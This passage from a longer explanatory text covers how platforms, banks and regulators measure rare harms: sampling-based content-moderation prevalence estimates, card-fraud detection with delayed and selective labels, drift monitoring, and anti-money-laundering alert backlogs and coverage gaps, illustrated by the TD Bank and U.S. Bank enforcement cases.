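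YouTube calls its version the Violative View Rate. Google paid the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett to assess the method, and he judged it sound in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021). Software scores videos by risk, and YouTube samples more heavily where it expects violations. In an example Barnett built to resemble YouTube, the riskiest 1% of views gets about 6% of the checks, while the safest 80% still gets just over half. With 4,000 checks a day and a true rate of 0.20%, a single day's estimate could easily be off by 0.1 percentage points. YouTube's actual quarterly estimate in early 2021 had a margin of error of only 0.01 points. That is precise enough to show a lasting trend, but random error in the daily estimates could hide a single bad day.

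Pinterest has made the daily figures more useful by having a language model label most of the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects items by their views and a risk score, then weights the results by inverse selection probability. Risk-based selection put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as selection by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each type of violation, Pinterest can detect a change of about 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company that relied on complaints would get different results.

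Meta excludes private messages from its estimates. Like an auditor who finds no errors in a sample, it can give only an upper limit for very rare violations. A sample of views also misses harmless posts that the software has removed, since nobody can view them any more. Meta measures those mistakes separately and puts the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that about one action in 12 was wrong. As Barnett points out, sampling measures the size of the problem but can't identify the violations outside the sample.

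### When the auditors are wrong

At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to improvements in reviewers' training and workflows, which changed how they labelled the samples. The estimate rose by about half, though users may have seen no more of this content than before.

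Reviewers' mistakes distort the estimate so much because violations, like card fraud, are rare. Suppose 0.2% of views show prohibited material, and reviewers recognise 90% of it but also wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless views. In a sample of 100,000 views, they would correctly mark 180 and wrongly mark 499. The measured rate would be 0.68%, more than three times the true one. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. The earlier audit of a million decisions has the same weakness. If its reviewers wrongly call one correct decision in 1,000 an error, about one of the two errors they found among the unflagged cases is probably not an error.

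Companies can measure these mistakes by slipping known cases into the reviewers' work without marking them as tests. Experts have already settled the right answers, so the results show what share *d* of violations the reviewers catch and what share *f* of harmless cases they wrongly mark. The auditors can then correct the estimate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the example, this gives (0.68% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 0.2%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If the auditors put *f* at 0.4% instead of 0.5%, they get 0.31%. They would need about 19,000 harmless test cases to measure *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point. Pinterest generally tracks its labelling errors over time without applying the correction. Dobi and colleagues found that labelling quality and shifts in topics often changed the daily figures more than sampling error did.

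Double review can help estimate reviewers' error rate without known answers. If two reviewers separately judge the same cases and disagree on 4% of them, one must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 2%. It could be higher, because double review can't reveal mistakes they share. Agreement also means less if the reviewers have talked first. Meta may have two people label a sample and a third decide when they disagree, which gives a better label but doesn't correct a misunderstanding all three picked up in training.

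Some disagreements arise because a rule is vague, and the estimate sometimes changes because the rule has changed. For example, YouTube's Violative View Rate rose slightly after it tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. In other fields, such as card fraud, it may take until weeks after the audit for anyone to learn whether a decision was right.

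### Rare and very large errors

Sampling controls frequent, moderate errors but gives weak protection against rare, very large ones. Suppose that among a million decisions, 1,000 errors cost €40 each and one costs €10 million. A random sample of 3,000 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one of the small errors, which cost €40,000 in total, but only a 0.3% chance of including the large one, which costs 250 times that total.

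Auditors who can see a decision's size in advance can improve those odds by checking everything above a certain value and sampling the rest. That rule would have picked out Citigroup's $444 billion basket, but the check would have saved money only if it had come before the first sale. The rule would not have picked out Knight's trades, which looked ordinary individually. A random sample of that day's trades would almost certainly have included some of the faulty ones, but an auditor who drew it the next morning would have found the fault after Knight had bought the shares.

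## Card fraud decisions and the long wait to learn whether they were right

An auditor can't yet count the frauds in even a random sample of this morning's card payments, because it will take weeks or months to learn whether most of them were fraudulent. Until then, the bank has to keep making decisions about new payments with software that learned from older ones.

### From the shop to the bank and back

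When a customer taps a card or clicks "pay", the shop's bank sends a message through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The message contains a few facts, such as the card number, the shop, the amount and the time, and the issuing bank has to reply while the customer waits. According to Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company processed 72 billion transactions in the quarter, 10% more than a year earlier. That is about 790 million a day, or 9,200 a second.

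The message alone gives little evidence of whether a payment is fraudulent, so the bank's software compares it with the cardholder's history. It computes numbers called features, such as her average spending, how many payments she has made today and how far this shop is from the last one. A model trained on past payments combines the features into a score, an estimate of the probability of fraud. The need for a fast decision limits how much the software can consider. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the payments company Ant International that has 250 milliseconds for the whole process. Fetching the history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and running the model takes another 47 on average.

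The bank then compares the score with a threshold. If *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* the loss from approving a fraud and *c* the cost of turning away an honest customer, refusing makes sense when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or

*p* > *c* / (*L* + *c*).

If turning away an honest customer costs the bank €20 in fees and goodwill, it should refuse a €400 phone order at any score above 4.8%, but a €40 order only above 33%. At a score of 5%, 19 of every 20 people it refuses are honest. For scores in a middle band, many banks therefore ask the customer to prove her identity, for instance by confirming the payment in the bank's app.

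Most payments go through. Visa gives an average approval rate of 96.3% for one of its authorization products, though some refusals have causes other than suspected fraud, such as an empty account. Ant intervenes in only 0.5% of payments because interventions bother honest customers. In a test on payments to small and medium-sized merchants, the 0.5% that its new model scored highest contained about 30% of the fraud, compared with 7% for its previous model. Even with the new model, Ant would still have missed about 70% of the fraud, which only later review could have found.

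### How the truth arrives

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2018 paper by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, gives the classic description of that later review, based on a working system at an industrial partner. In that system, only security checks and a few hand-written rules could block a payment in real time. The model scored payments that the bank had already authorized, and investigators phoned the cardholders behind the most suspicious ones. If a cardholder denied making the purchase, the bank blocked the card and the investigator checked the card's other recent payments.

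Investigators can make only so many calls a day, so for nearly all payments the bank waits for the cardholder to complain. If she hasn't done so after a set period, perhaps a month, the bank counts the payment as genuine, although some of the payments it counts this way are frauds that nobody noticed.

The bank therefore has a few fresh labels from investigators and many older ones based on whether cardholders disputed a payment. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argued that it shouldn't pool them. The investigators' labels cover only payments that already looked suspicious, so a model trained on them learns little about ordinary shopping. The older labels cover ordinary shopping too, but they describe last month's fraud and would outweigh the fresh ones in a pooled training set. The researchers instead trained one model on each set and averaged the two scores. In tests on more than 75 million online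 purchases, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, this method detected fraud more effectively than training on the pooled labels.

The wait for a stolen card to be blocked is often longer than the wait for more evidence of fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the time from the first fraud on a card until the card was blocked. Only 1% of the stolen cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, though most were blocked within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud. Those payments give the thief more money, but the bank can also use them as evidence to reconsider a payment it has approved.

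Formal fraud reports take longer. For payments in April and May 2026, Han and colleagues counted the fraud that banks and cardholders had reported by October 26. About 66% of those reports had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 86% within 60 and 94% within 90. If Ant had treated every undisputed payment as genuine after 30 days, it would have mislabelled about a third of this fraud. The percentages leave out any fraud nobody had reported by October 26.

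*Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026), a paper from Mastercard, uses a hypothetical example to show how information about fraud is lost. Of 10,000 fraudulent payments, banks decline 4,000 and so never confirm them as fraud. Another 2,000 go unreported because cardholders miss them or banks absorb the loss. Reports on 1,500 more arrive too late to train the next model. About 200 of the remaining 2,500 carry the wrong label, for example because a bank recorded a theft as an ordinary dispute with the shop. The model learns from about 2,300 correctly labelled frauds, mostly ones that careful banks reported quickly.

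### How a dashboard can improve while fraud doubles

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a week. In January 0.1% of them were fraudulent, and cardholders have since reported all of that fraud, so the January figure on the bank's dashboard is correct. In June the true rate doubles to 0.2%, or 2,000 frauds a week. Cardholders report only 20% of fraud within seven days, so a week later the bank knows of 400 frauds and its dashboard shows 0.04%. A manager who compares June with January will think that fraud has fallen by more than half, and may loosen the threshold.

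The bank can correct for this if it knows what share of fraud cardholders normally report within a given time, called reporting completeness:

estimated fraud rate = reported fraud rate / reporting completeness.

Here that gives 0.04% / 0.20, or 0.2%, which is right. The bank could also compare June's seven-day figure with January's, which was 0.02%, and see the doubling without estimating the true rate. The correction is less reliable for a small business. With 10,000 payments and 20 frauds, it would have about four reports after a week, which could come from anything from about 5 to 50 frauds.

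Both methods assume that people report fraud as quickly as they used to. If thieves switch to small charges that cardholders are slower to notice, completeness at seven days might fall to 10%. The dashboard would then show 0.02%, the same as January's seven-day figure, and the corrected estimate would be 0.1%, so neither figure would show the doubling. If the bank's app instead starts sending a notification for every purchase and completeness rises to 40%, the corrected estimate would be 0.4%, twice the true rate.

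In June, the bank doesn't yet know how many of June's reports will eventually arrive, so it has to use an older month's figure to estimate how complete they are. At Ant, completeness after 30 days was 67% for April's payments and 64% for May's, so correcting May's figure with April's would have underestimated fraud by about 5%. That error is small, but these were two ordinary months. Dhama warns that delays differ between banks and types of payment, and that thieves can concentrate their fraud where they know reports arrive slowest, which may be in cross-border purchases.

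*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a real case in which the count of confirmed frauds stopped rising while the detection system kept flagging new users. The paper attributes the gap to missing labels, though on a chart it looks as if the fraud had ended and the system had begun flagging innocent people. It warns that precision calculated from the confirmed cases would be too low.

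Late labels distort a comparison less when the models run side by side. Han and colleagues randomly divided about 28 million payments among three models. The newest model's chargeback rate was 38% lower than the oldest's (a chargeback is a payment that a bank takes back from the shop after a dispute). Some payments were less than two weeks old at the last count, so all three rates were too low. But the same delays applied to all three groups, so the comparison is fair unless one model is especially good at stopping the kinds of fraud that people report quickly.

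### Payments that never get a label

A bank that waits long enough will learn about most of the fraud it approved, but not whether the payments it declined were fraudulent. If it declines a phone purchase that the cardholder really did make on holiday, she has no charge to dispute, and the bank's records show a suspicious payment that it stopped. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

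*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are only delayed from labels whose arrival also depends on the decision. If neither the decision nor the outcome affects which labels arrive or when, an estimate from the verified cases is out of date but otherwise sound. If the decision does affect them, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer won't correct it.

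The missing labels can cover a large share of a bank's transactions. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used data from a large card issuer whose risk systems declined about half of all transactions. The fraud rate among the payments it approved was 0.42%. These figures don't show whether the issuer was under heavy attack or turning away huge numbers of honest customers.

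Some systems fill the gap by recording every blocked case as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that some of these cases are false positives, so a model trained on them learns from wrong labels, which accumulate over time. If the software wrongly refuses travellers this year, next year's version will train on thousands of travellers mislabelled as fraudsters, and the bank's own errors would seem to confirm its suspicions.

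### Approving payments the bank would rather refuse

To find out how many of its refusals are wrong, a bank can approve a small random share of the payments it would otherwise refuse and wait for the labels. In the invented example from the first section, software flags 10,790 of a million payments, and only 800 of those are fraudulent. If the bank declines them all, it turns away 9,990 honest purchases without knowing it. If it instead approves a random 5% of them, or about 540, it will find about 40 frauds and 500 honest purchases once the labels arrive.

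Each of these payments had a one-in-20 chance of approval, so each gets a weight of 20, as in a stratified audit. The 40 frauds stand for 800 and the 500 honest payments for 10,000. With a sample this size, the bank could be fairly sure that the precision of its refusals was between about 5% and 10%. At €100 per fraud, the experiment would cost €4,000. It would also let 500 customers make purchases the bank would otherwise have refused, and the fees on those would recover a little of the cost.

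Ant went further in its test on small and medium-sized merchants. For the first eight weeks, Han and colleagues had all the models score payments without acting on the scores, because a blocked payment can't produce a chargeback. This gave them labels across the whole range of scores, but they had to accept whatever fraud the models would have stopped. A 5% sample is much cheaper and can run permanently.

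If a bank draws separately for each attempt, a thief who keeps trying has about an even chance of success after 14 attempts. Drawing once per card would prevent that, but thieves change cards. In one history that Han and colleagues traced, someone whose payment had failed tried a second card on the same device, then a third card on a new device, and succeeded two minutes after the first attempt. The bank might also lower the chance of approval for large payments and give more weight to those it approves, but, as in any audit, it can't exclude large payments completely.

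The known chances of approval are what make the reweighting trustworthy. Dhama proposes a way to recover the true fraud rate from ordinary records by giving each label the same kind of weight, based on its chance of having survived every stage. In the example of 10,000 frauds, 60% got past the bank's decision, two-thirds of those led to a report, and 62.5% of the reports arrived in time. Multiplied together, these give 25%, so each of the 2,500 labels stands for four frauds. (Dhama corrects separately for wrong labels.)

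Without random approvals, however, the bank has to estimate the first of those chances, and the method assumes that declined payments are no more fraudulent than approved ones with the same recorded features. If the bank declined them because of an internal alert that isn't in the data, the method will understate the fraud among them. The method also fails if the bank always declines payments above a certain score, because it then has no approved payments above that score to reweight. Random approvals solve both problems, though the bank still has to estimate how much fraud goes unreported.

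The same argument applies to investigators' phone calls. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a paper on insurance claims, warns that an insurer that investigates only the most suspicious claims can get a false picture of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, but giving more suspicious ones a higher chance of selection. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had considered asking investigators to check payments just to learn from them, but thought it unrealistic. Investigators would ignore requests to look into payments that were probably genuine, and every such call would displace one about a more likely fraud. Random approvals avoid most of this objection because cardholders supply the labels without extra calls from investigators, though the bank has to wait months for them.

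### Watching for change without labels

In the meantime, banks monitor what they can see immediately. Their software compares this week's features and scores with those of an earlier period, and an unusual change, called drift, sets off an alarm. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank sorts payments into bands, for example by score, and calculates

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*),

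where *eᵢ* is the share of payments in band *i* during the earlier period and *aᵢ* is the share now. If nothing has changed, the index is zero. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that financial firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, a convention with little theory behind it.

That threshold can be far too high for something as rare as fraud. Suppose payments fall into either a high-risk or a low-risk band, and the high-risk share triples from its normal 1% to 3%. A bank's fraud team would treat this as an emergency, but the index would rise only to about 0.02. A shift in ordinary shopping before Christmas could easily produce a larger value, even though it might not harm the model.

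A better measure would still miss some changes. Suppose thieves used to buy phones from shops where the cardholder had never been, and now take over her account at her usual supermarket and buy gift cards for the amounts she normally spends. The features and scores look the same as before, but those features now indicate a higher risk. Solozobov tested this on a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions by introducing artificial changes and withholding the labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitoring caught every change that affected the features, but none that altered only the link between features and fraud.

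Some tools estimate a model's accuracy from its own scores. If the model gives 100 payments a 3% chance of fraud each, the tool estimates that three are fraudulent. This works as long as about 3% of payments with that score really are fraudulent, but a new fraud method changes that rate.

Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard got further by training a second, more complex model to predict the first one's mistakes. In a six-month test on two datasets, it detected the decline in month four, while the standard methods did so in month five or six. By month six, the share of fraud by value that the first model caught on card transactions had fallen by 56%, and its false positives had tripled. The second model estimated the rise in false positives fairly well but underestimated the fall in detected fraud, at 34%. A warning one or two months earlier is useful when labels take up to six months to arrive.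 But the second model also learned from past mistakes and uses the same features as the first, so the gift-card thieves could get past both.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that this limit is fundamental. Two banks can have identical records up to this minute, even if every payment the software is now approving is honest at one bank and fraudulent at the other. No calculation based on those records can guarantee a low fraud rate at both. To get a guarantee, a bank has to assume something about how fast fraud can change.

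Deng's method makes that assumption explicit by adding an allowance for the age of the evidence. Suppose a bank will tolerate 0.5% fraud among automatically approved payments. Its random audits show that the rate was at most 0.3%, and it assumes that fraud can rise by no more than 0.004 percentage points a day. If the audit results are 40 days old on average, the bank adds 0.16 points, gets 0.46% and can keep approving payments automatically. At 60 days it gets 0.54% and has to send those payments to human reviewers until it has newer evidence. More audits provide newer evidence but take up the reviewers' time. In one of Deng's simulations, software handled 84% of cases, yet people reviewed 24% because they were also auditing some of the automatic decisions.

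### Why banks can live with the wait

A bank can survive being wrong about its fraud rate for two months. For a bank that handles a million payments a day averaging €50, a rise in fraud from 0.1% to 0.2% costs an extra €50,000 a day, or €3 million over 60 days, which is about what Knight Capital lost every 20 seconds. Losses stay limited because each fraud is small, card limits cap what a thief can take, and the bank can cancel one card without stopping anyone else's payments.

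The large number of payments also helps a bank learn from fraud. A bank that approved one huge loan a year would learn almost nothing from a default, but it can tell from 400 fraud reports in a week which shops, devices or amounts have become risky. It can then change a rule in time to protect other cardholders.

Victims usually get their money back because the law determines who bears the loss. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), the EU's 2015 payment services directive requires immediate reimbursement of unauthorized payments and puts the burden of proof on the payment provider. Banks or shops therefore bear the cost of fraud that cardholders report, which gives them a reason to prevent further fraud.

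Wrongful refusals don't create the same pressure. An honest customer whose card is refused has no money to claim back, and she may just pay with another card. The bank loses a small fee, and it may lose the customer months later without ever finding out why she left. It can reduce its fraud losses by refusing more and more honest people, and unless it approves a random sample of the payments it would otherwise refuse, it will see only the lower losses in its own figures.

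## Why money-laundering alerts pile up and what the monitoring misses

When a cardholder spots a fraudulent purchase and complains, the bank learns that its software made a mistake. Banks get no such complaints about money laundering, the disguising of criminal money as honest income. The launderer is the bank's own customer and wants the payment to go through, and the victims of the original crime rarely know which bank the money passed through. Banks therefore have to look for laundering themselves, and US, UK and EU law requires them to report what they find.

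### From an alert to a police file

Large banks run their transactions through software with a set of rules, called scenarios. One scenario might flag personal accounts that receive more than $10,000 in transfers within five days. When activity matches a scenario, the software raises an alert, and an analyst checks for an ordinary explanation. If there isn't one, an investigator reviews the customer's history and decides whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report. In the US, these reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, and police and prosecutors can search them. Some reports start an investigation, while others go unread until a detective searches for a name.

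The money has usually moved before the analyst opens the alert. Da Ying Sze laundered about $474 million through TD Bank in the US by depositing cash and immediately moving it out as wires and official bank checks, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank admitted as part of a guilty plea in 2024. A bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it detects suspicious facts, but US guidance doesn't count an automatic alert as detection, so the alert can wait in a queue before the 30 days begin. Almost none of the payment that set off the alert can be recovered. The report can still help stop the customer's later payments if someone acts on it.

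### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 10 million transactions, of which 1,000, or one in 10,000, are illicit. Its software flags 80% of the illicit transactions and 0.2% of the legitimate ones. That produces 800 true alerts and about 20,000 false ones, so about 4% of the alerts are correct.

Even if the software caught all 1,000 illicit transactions, precision would rise only to about 5%. For half of the alerts to be true, the bank would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.008%. Anyone who searches for rare events has the same problem, including companies that use AI monitors to check what AI agents do.

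People in the industry often say that 90% to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false positives. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post on a software vendor's blog, credits that range to the consultancy PwC. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, repeats it as an average. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* raises it to "over 95%" and credits Global Investigations Review, a legal journal. Microsoft puts the range at 95% to 98% in a piece that criticises older monitoring systems. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* credits "more than 90%" to McKinsey and 85% to 90% to the research firm Everest Group. Several of these companies sell a remedy for false alerts, and none of them explains how the false positives were counted.

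A survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobbying group for large American banks, provides firmer evidence. In 2017, the 19 banks surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. The share of alerts that contributed to a report may be higher than 4%, because investigators often combine several alerts in one report. The popular range is therefore plausible, but it measures how often alerts lead to reports rather than how often they identify money laundering. Investigators may dismiss an alert about a launderer who had a good story, or report an honest person with unusual habits. Banks seldom learn whether a customer was laundering money, so their labels are far worse than those they have for card fraud.

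Everest Group estimates that the first review of an alert takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to Sanction Scanner. At that pace, reviewing the 20,000 false alerts in the example would take 10,000 to 15,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for six to nine people.

### How a small shortage becomes a long queue

Suppose a bank's software raises 1,000 alerts a day and its analysts can review 950. The queue grows by 50 a day, so after 200 days it holds 10,000 alerts, about 10.5 days' work. If the analysts take the oldest first, an alert raised that day waits that long before anyone reads it. After 570 days the wait reaches 30 days.

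Hiring enough people to review 1,000 alerts a day would stop the queue from growing but would not shorten it. To clear 10,000 alerts in 50 days, the bank would have to review 1,200 a day, about 26% more than its existing staff can. Raising the thresholds is much cheaper than hiring. If higher thresholds cut the number of new alerts to 900 a day, the existing staff would clear the queue in 200 days.

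When managers raise the alert threshold, the queue shrinks, and precision rises if the lost alerts are mostly weak ones. But managers don't see the illicit payments that no longer set off an alert. To find those, the bank has to audit the unflagged cases by investigating a sample from just below the threshold.

U.S. Bank ran such tests and then stopped because of what they showed. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how the bank, which then had more than $340 billion in assets, limited the number of alerts to suit a staff of about 30 investigators. It capped alerts from the six scenarios that produced the most. In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions they had sampled below the limits had led to a suspicious activity report. Justice Department prosecutors gave a lower figure, more than 25%, for the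 tests in general. The bank ended the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps.

Those results also show why the 90% to 95% figure can mislead. Cases just below a sensible threshold should be weaker than those above it. If a quarter or half of them warrant a report, the threshold is far too high, even if analysts complain about many false alerts. When U.S. Bank later reviewed part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million.

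### TD Bank's unmonitored trillions

At TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, most transactions never reached the software that raises money-laundering alerts. From about 2011 the bank did not monitor domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries American wages and bill payments. It also did not monitor most checks or any transfers between accounts at the bank.

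Between January 1, 2018 and April 12, 2024, TD's monitoring missed 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. These included many wage payments and electricity bills, and the transactions TD did monitor were about four times as large on average. But for more than a decade, the bank never systematically checked whether it was safe to leave the others unmonitored.

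Precision would not have revealed the gap. Suppose the software in the earlier example monitors only 8% of the 10 million transactions. If the illicit payments are spread evenly, it raises 64 true alerts and 1,600 false ones. Precision is still about 4% and analysts have far fewer alerts to review, but the bank now misses 936 of the 1,000 illicit payments instead of 200.

Some of TD's scenarios covered a product but set thresholds its customers were unlikely to reach. In 2020 the bank added payments through Zelle, a popular app for sending money between people, to two scenarios written for wire transfers, and then told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle. The scenarios flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. Zelle customers could move only $10,000 in 30 days, so they would have had to use nearly all of that limit within five days to trigger an alert.

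Three laundering networks moved about $670 million through TD. Sze gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, and some of them knew what they were seeing. "You guys really need to shut this down LOL," one branch manager wrote to another. A scenario for large cash deposits by businesses might have caught some of this money, but the bank had switched it off in 2011, intending the change to be temporary. Another network ran shell companies that claimed to deal in gold and diamonds. It moved nearly $120 million over 13 months before TD filed its first report on them, which it did only after the police had contacted the bank.

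TD pleaded guilty in October 2024. ABA Banking Journal (2024) lists a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452.4 million and a civil penalty of $1.3 billion from FinCEN. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed another $450 million (OCC, *Fact Sheet*, 2024), and the Federal Reserve imposed $123.5 million. Because the last two amounts count towards the others, TD paid a little over $3 billion in total. It also accepted five years' probation and independent monitors. FinCEN found that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions.

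### A backlog is a different failure

A bank can miss money laundering because a coverage gap means it never raises an alert, or because a backlog means it reads the alert too late. TD had both problems. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes more than 70,000 waiting alerts in 2018, when analysts handled fewer than 60% on time. TD neither admitted nor denied the parts of this order that go beyond its guilty plea.

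TD cleared that queue by 2020 with more staff and overtime, but a backlog then formed in account closures. As investigators caught up with old alerts, they asked the bank to close more accounts, and until about the summer of 2019 one employee reviewed all the requests for retail customers. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting for closure received more than $5 billion. In October 2018, investigators asked to close the accounts of a brokerage firm with over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity. The bank didn't close them until the following July, so the exposure window stayed open after the activity had been detected.

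The coverage gap also kept the backlog down. TD estimated that a planned replacement for its old monitoring system would require almost three times as many staff to handle alerts. Updating the list of high-risk countries in the cash-machine scenarios would have raised their monthly alerts by more than 250%. Managers approved only changes to the high-risk country scenarios that would not increase false positives. A bank that judges its monitoring by the size of its alert backlog has a reason not to close such gaps.

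European regulators have fined firms both for reporting suspicions late and for failing to monitor transactions. In November 2025 Germany's BaFin fined J.P. Morgan SE, the American bank's EU subsidiary, €45 million because it had systematically filed its suspicion reports late between October 2021 and September 2022. The same month, the Central Bank of Ireland fined the crypto exchange Coinbase Europe €21.5 million. Faulty settings had kept about 30 million transactions, worth more than €176 billion, from proper monitoring over a 12-month period. Coinbase then took almost three years to finish checking this backlog and reported 2,708 suspicions.

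In Britain, Santander's anti-laundering team recommended closing one customer's account in March 2014, but the bank did not act until September 2015, and millions of pounds passed through the account in the meantime, according to FF News. Metro Bank's failure was closer to TD's. The law firm CMS reports that, because of an error in its automated monitoring, Metro did not properly check more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion between 2016 and 2020. Until December 2020, the bank had no consistent way of checking that all relevant transactions reached the monitoring system. Comparing the number of payments made with the number screened would have exposed the gap, and is much simpler than spotting a launderer.

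Even full monitoring coverage is of limited use if the bank doesn't know what is normal for a customer. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Nationwide, a building society, £44.1 million over poor monitoring and out-of-date customer records between 2016 and 2021. CMS reports that one customer received more than £27 million in fraudulent Covid furlough payments through personal accounts.

### Sorting alerts by machine and pooling data

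Many banks now use machine learning to decide which alerts to read first. The model learns from investigators' past decisions and estimates how likely each new alert is to end in a report. Suppose the model discards 60% of the false alerts in the example and keeps 95% of the true ones. Analysts would then review about 8,760 alerts instead of 20,800, and precision would rise from 4% to 9%. The bank would lose 40 true alerts, but it could easily make up for them by lowering a threshold and using the spare hours to review the extra alerts.

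Google said in 2023 that its system had found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity at HSBC while cutting alerts by more than 60%. Google sells the system, and "confirmed" means that the bank's own investigators agreed. In a more careful test published in 2020, Jullum, Løland and colleagues used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, and their model outperformed the bank's existing method. They also found that a model can do worse if its training data leave out the alerts that investigators dismissed and the ordinary payments that nobody examined.

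A model that only sorts alerts can't correct a coverage gap, because it never receives the payments that the scenarios didn't flag. It will also learn to discard alerts for any kind of laundering that investigators have always overlooked. The bank therefore still has to read a random sample of the alerts the model discards.

Launderers also spread their payments across several banks, so that each bank sees only a piece that looks ordinary. In 2023 the Bank for International Settlements' Project Aurora tested pooling payment data across banks, using artificial data. Analysing the pooled data uncovered up to three times as many laundering schemes as separate monitoring by each bank, with up to 80% fewer false positives. Real banks have messier data and never learn about all the laundering they missed, so it is uncertain how much they would gain. Pooling also exposes millions of innocent people's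 payments to more companies. Five Dutch banks founded a joint monitoring company in 2020 but decided to wind it down after the EU adopted tighter rules on such sharing.

### Reform in the US and the EU

On April 7, 2026 the US Treasury proposed what FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls a fundamental reform of banks' anti-laundering programmes. Banks would have more freedom to concentrate on their riskiest customers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposal also encourages the use of AI, and a bank with an established programme would face significant supervisory action only for "significant or systemic" failures. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. A separate proposal on November 17 would, among other changes, write into the rules an existing exemption that means banks need not identify a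 company's owners again each time it opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The public can comment on it for 60 days after official publication.

Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, describes a debate over whether the overhaul will make supervision smarter or weaker. The answer depends largely on testing. A bank can sensibly stop reading a class of alerts after sampling it and finding almost nothing. But from 2018 to 2022, TD Bank tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios, although a senior manager had assured colleagues in 2018 that it tested them for every scenario. TD's failures would have counted as systemic under almost any definition, but without tests a supervisor may mistake a gap of that size for a technical detail.

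The EU is centralizing more of its anti-laundering regulation. A single set of rules is due to apply in all member states from July 10, 2027. A new authority in Frankfurt is to supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms directly from 2028, and national regulators will continue to supervise the rest.

### What the reports are worth

Defenders of the system point to how widely investigators use banks' reports. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used them in investigations between 2015 and 2018. A report that seems useless alone may also be part of a pattern that no single bank could see. According to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN linked 33,904 reports to overseas investment scams and identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity.

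Sze's case offers some evidence that controls deter money laundering. He tried to launder money through numerous financial institutions and chose TD for most of it because its policies were by far the most permissive. Controls at the other institutions evidently got in his way, but they moved much of his business to TD without ending it. The benefit of one bank's good monitoring therefore depends on what its competitors do.

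Critics point first to how little money the authorities recover. Europol estimated that authorities in the EU confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014, and it later found that only about a tenth of suspicion reports led to further investigation. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, banks that kept track said a median of 4% of their reports brought a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The 19 banks surveyed together spent about $2.4 billion a year on compliance. These figures don't settle whether the monitoring works, because police can use a report without calling the bank, and confiscation also depends on courts and on cooperation with other countries. Most investigators do use the reports, but that doesn't show how many cases would have failed without them.

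The evidence supports keeping the reports as a record that investigators can search long after a payment, but gives much less support to the claim that they stop dirty money in transit. It also doesn't show that, when there are already a million alerts, one more is worth the 30 minutes an analyst spends on it.

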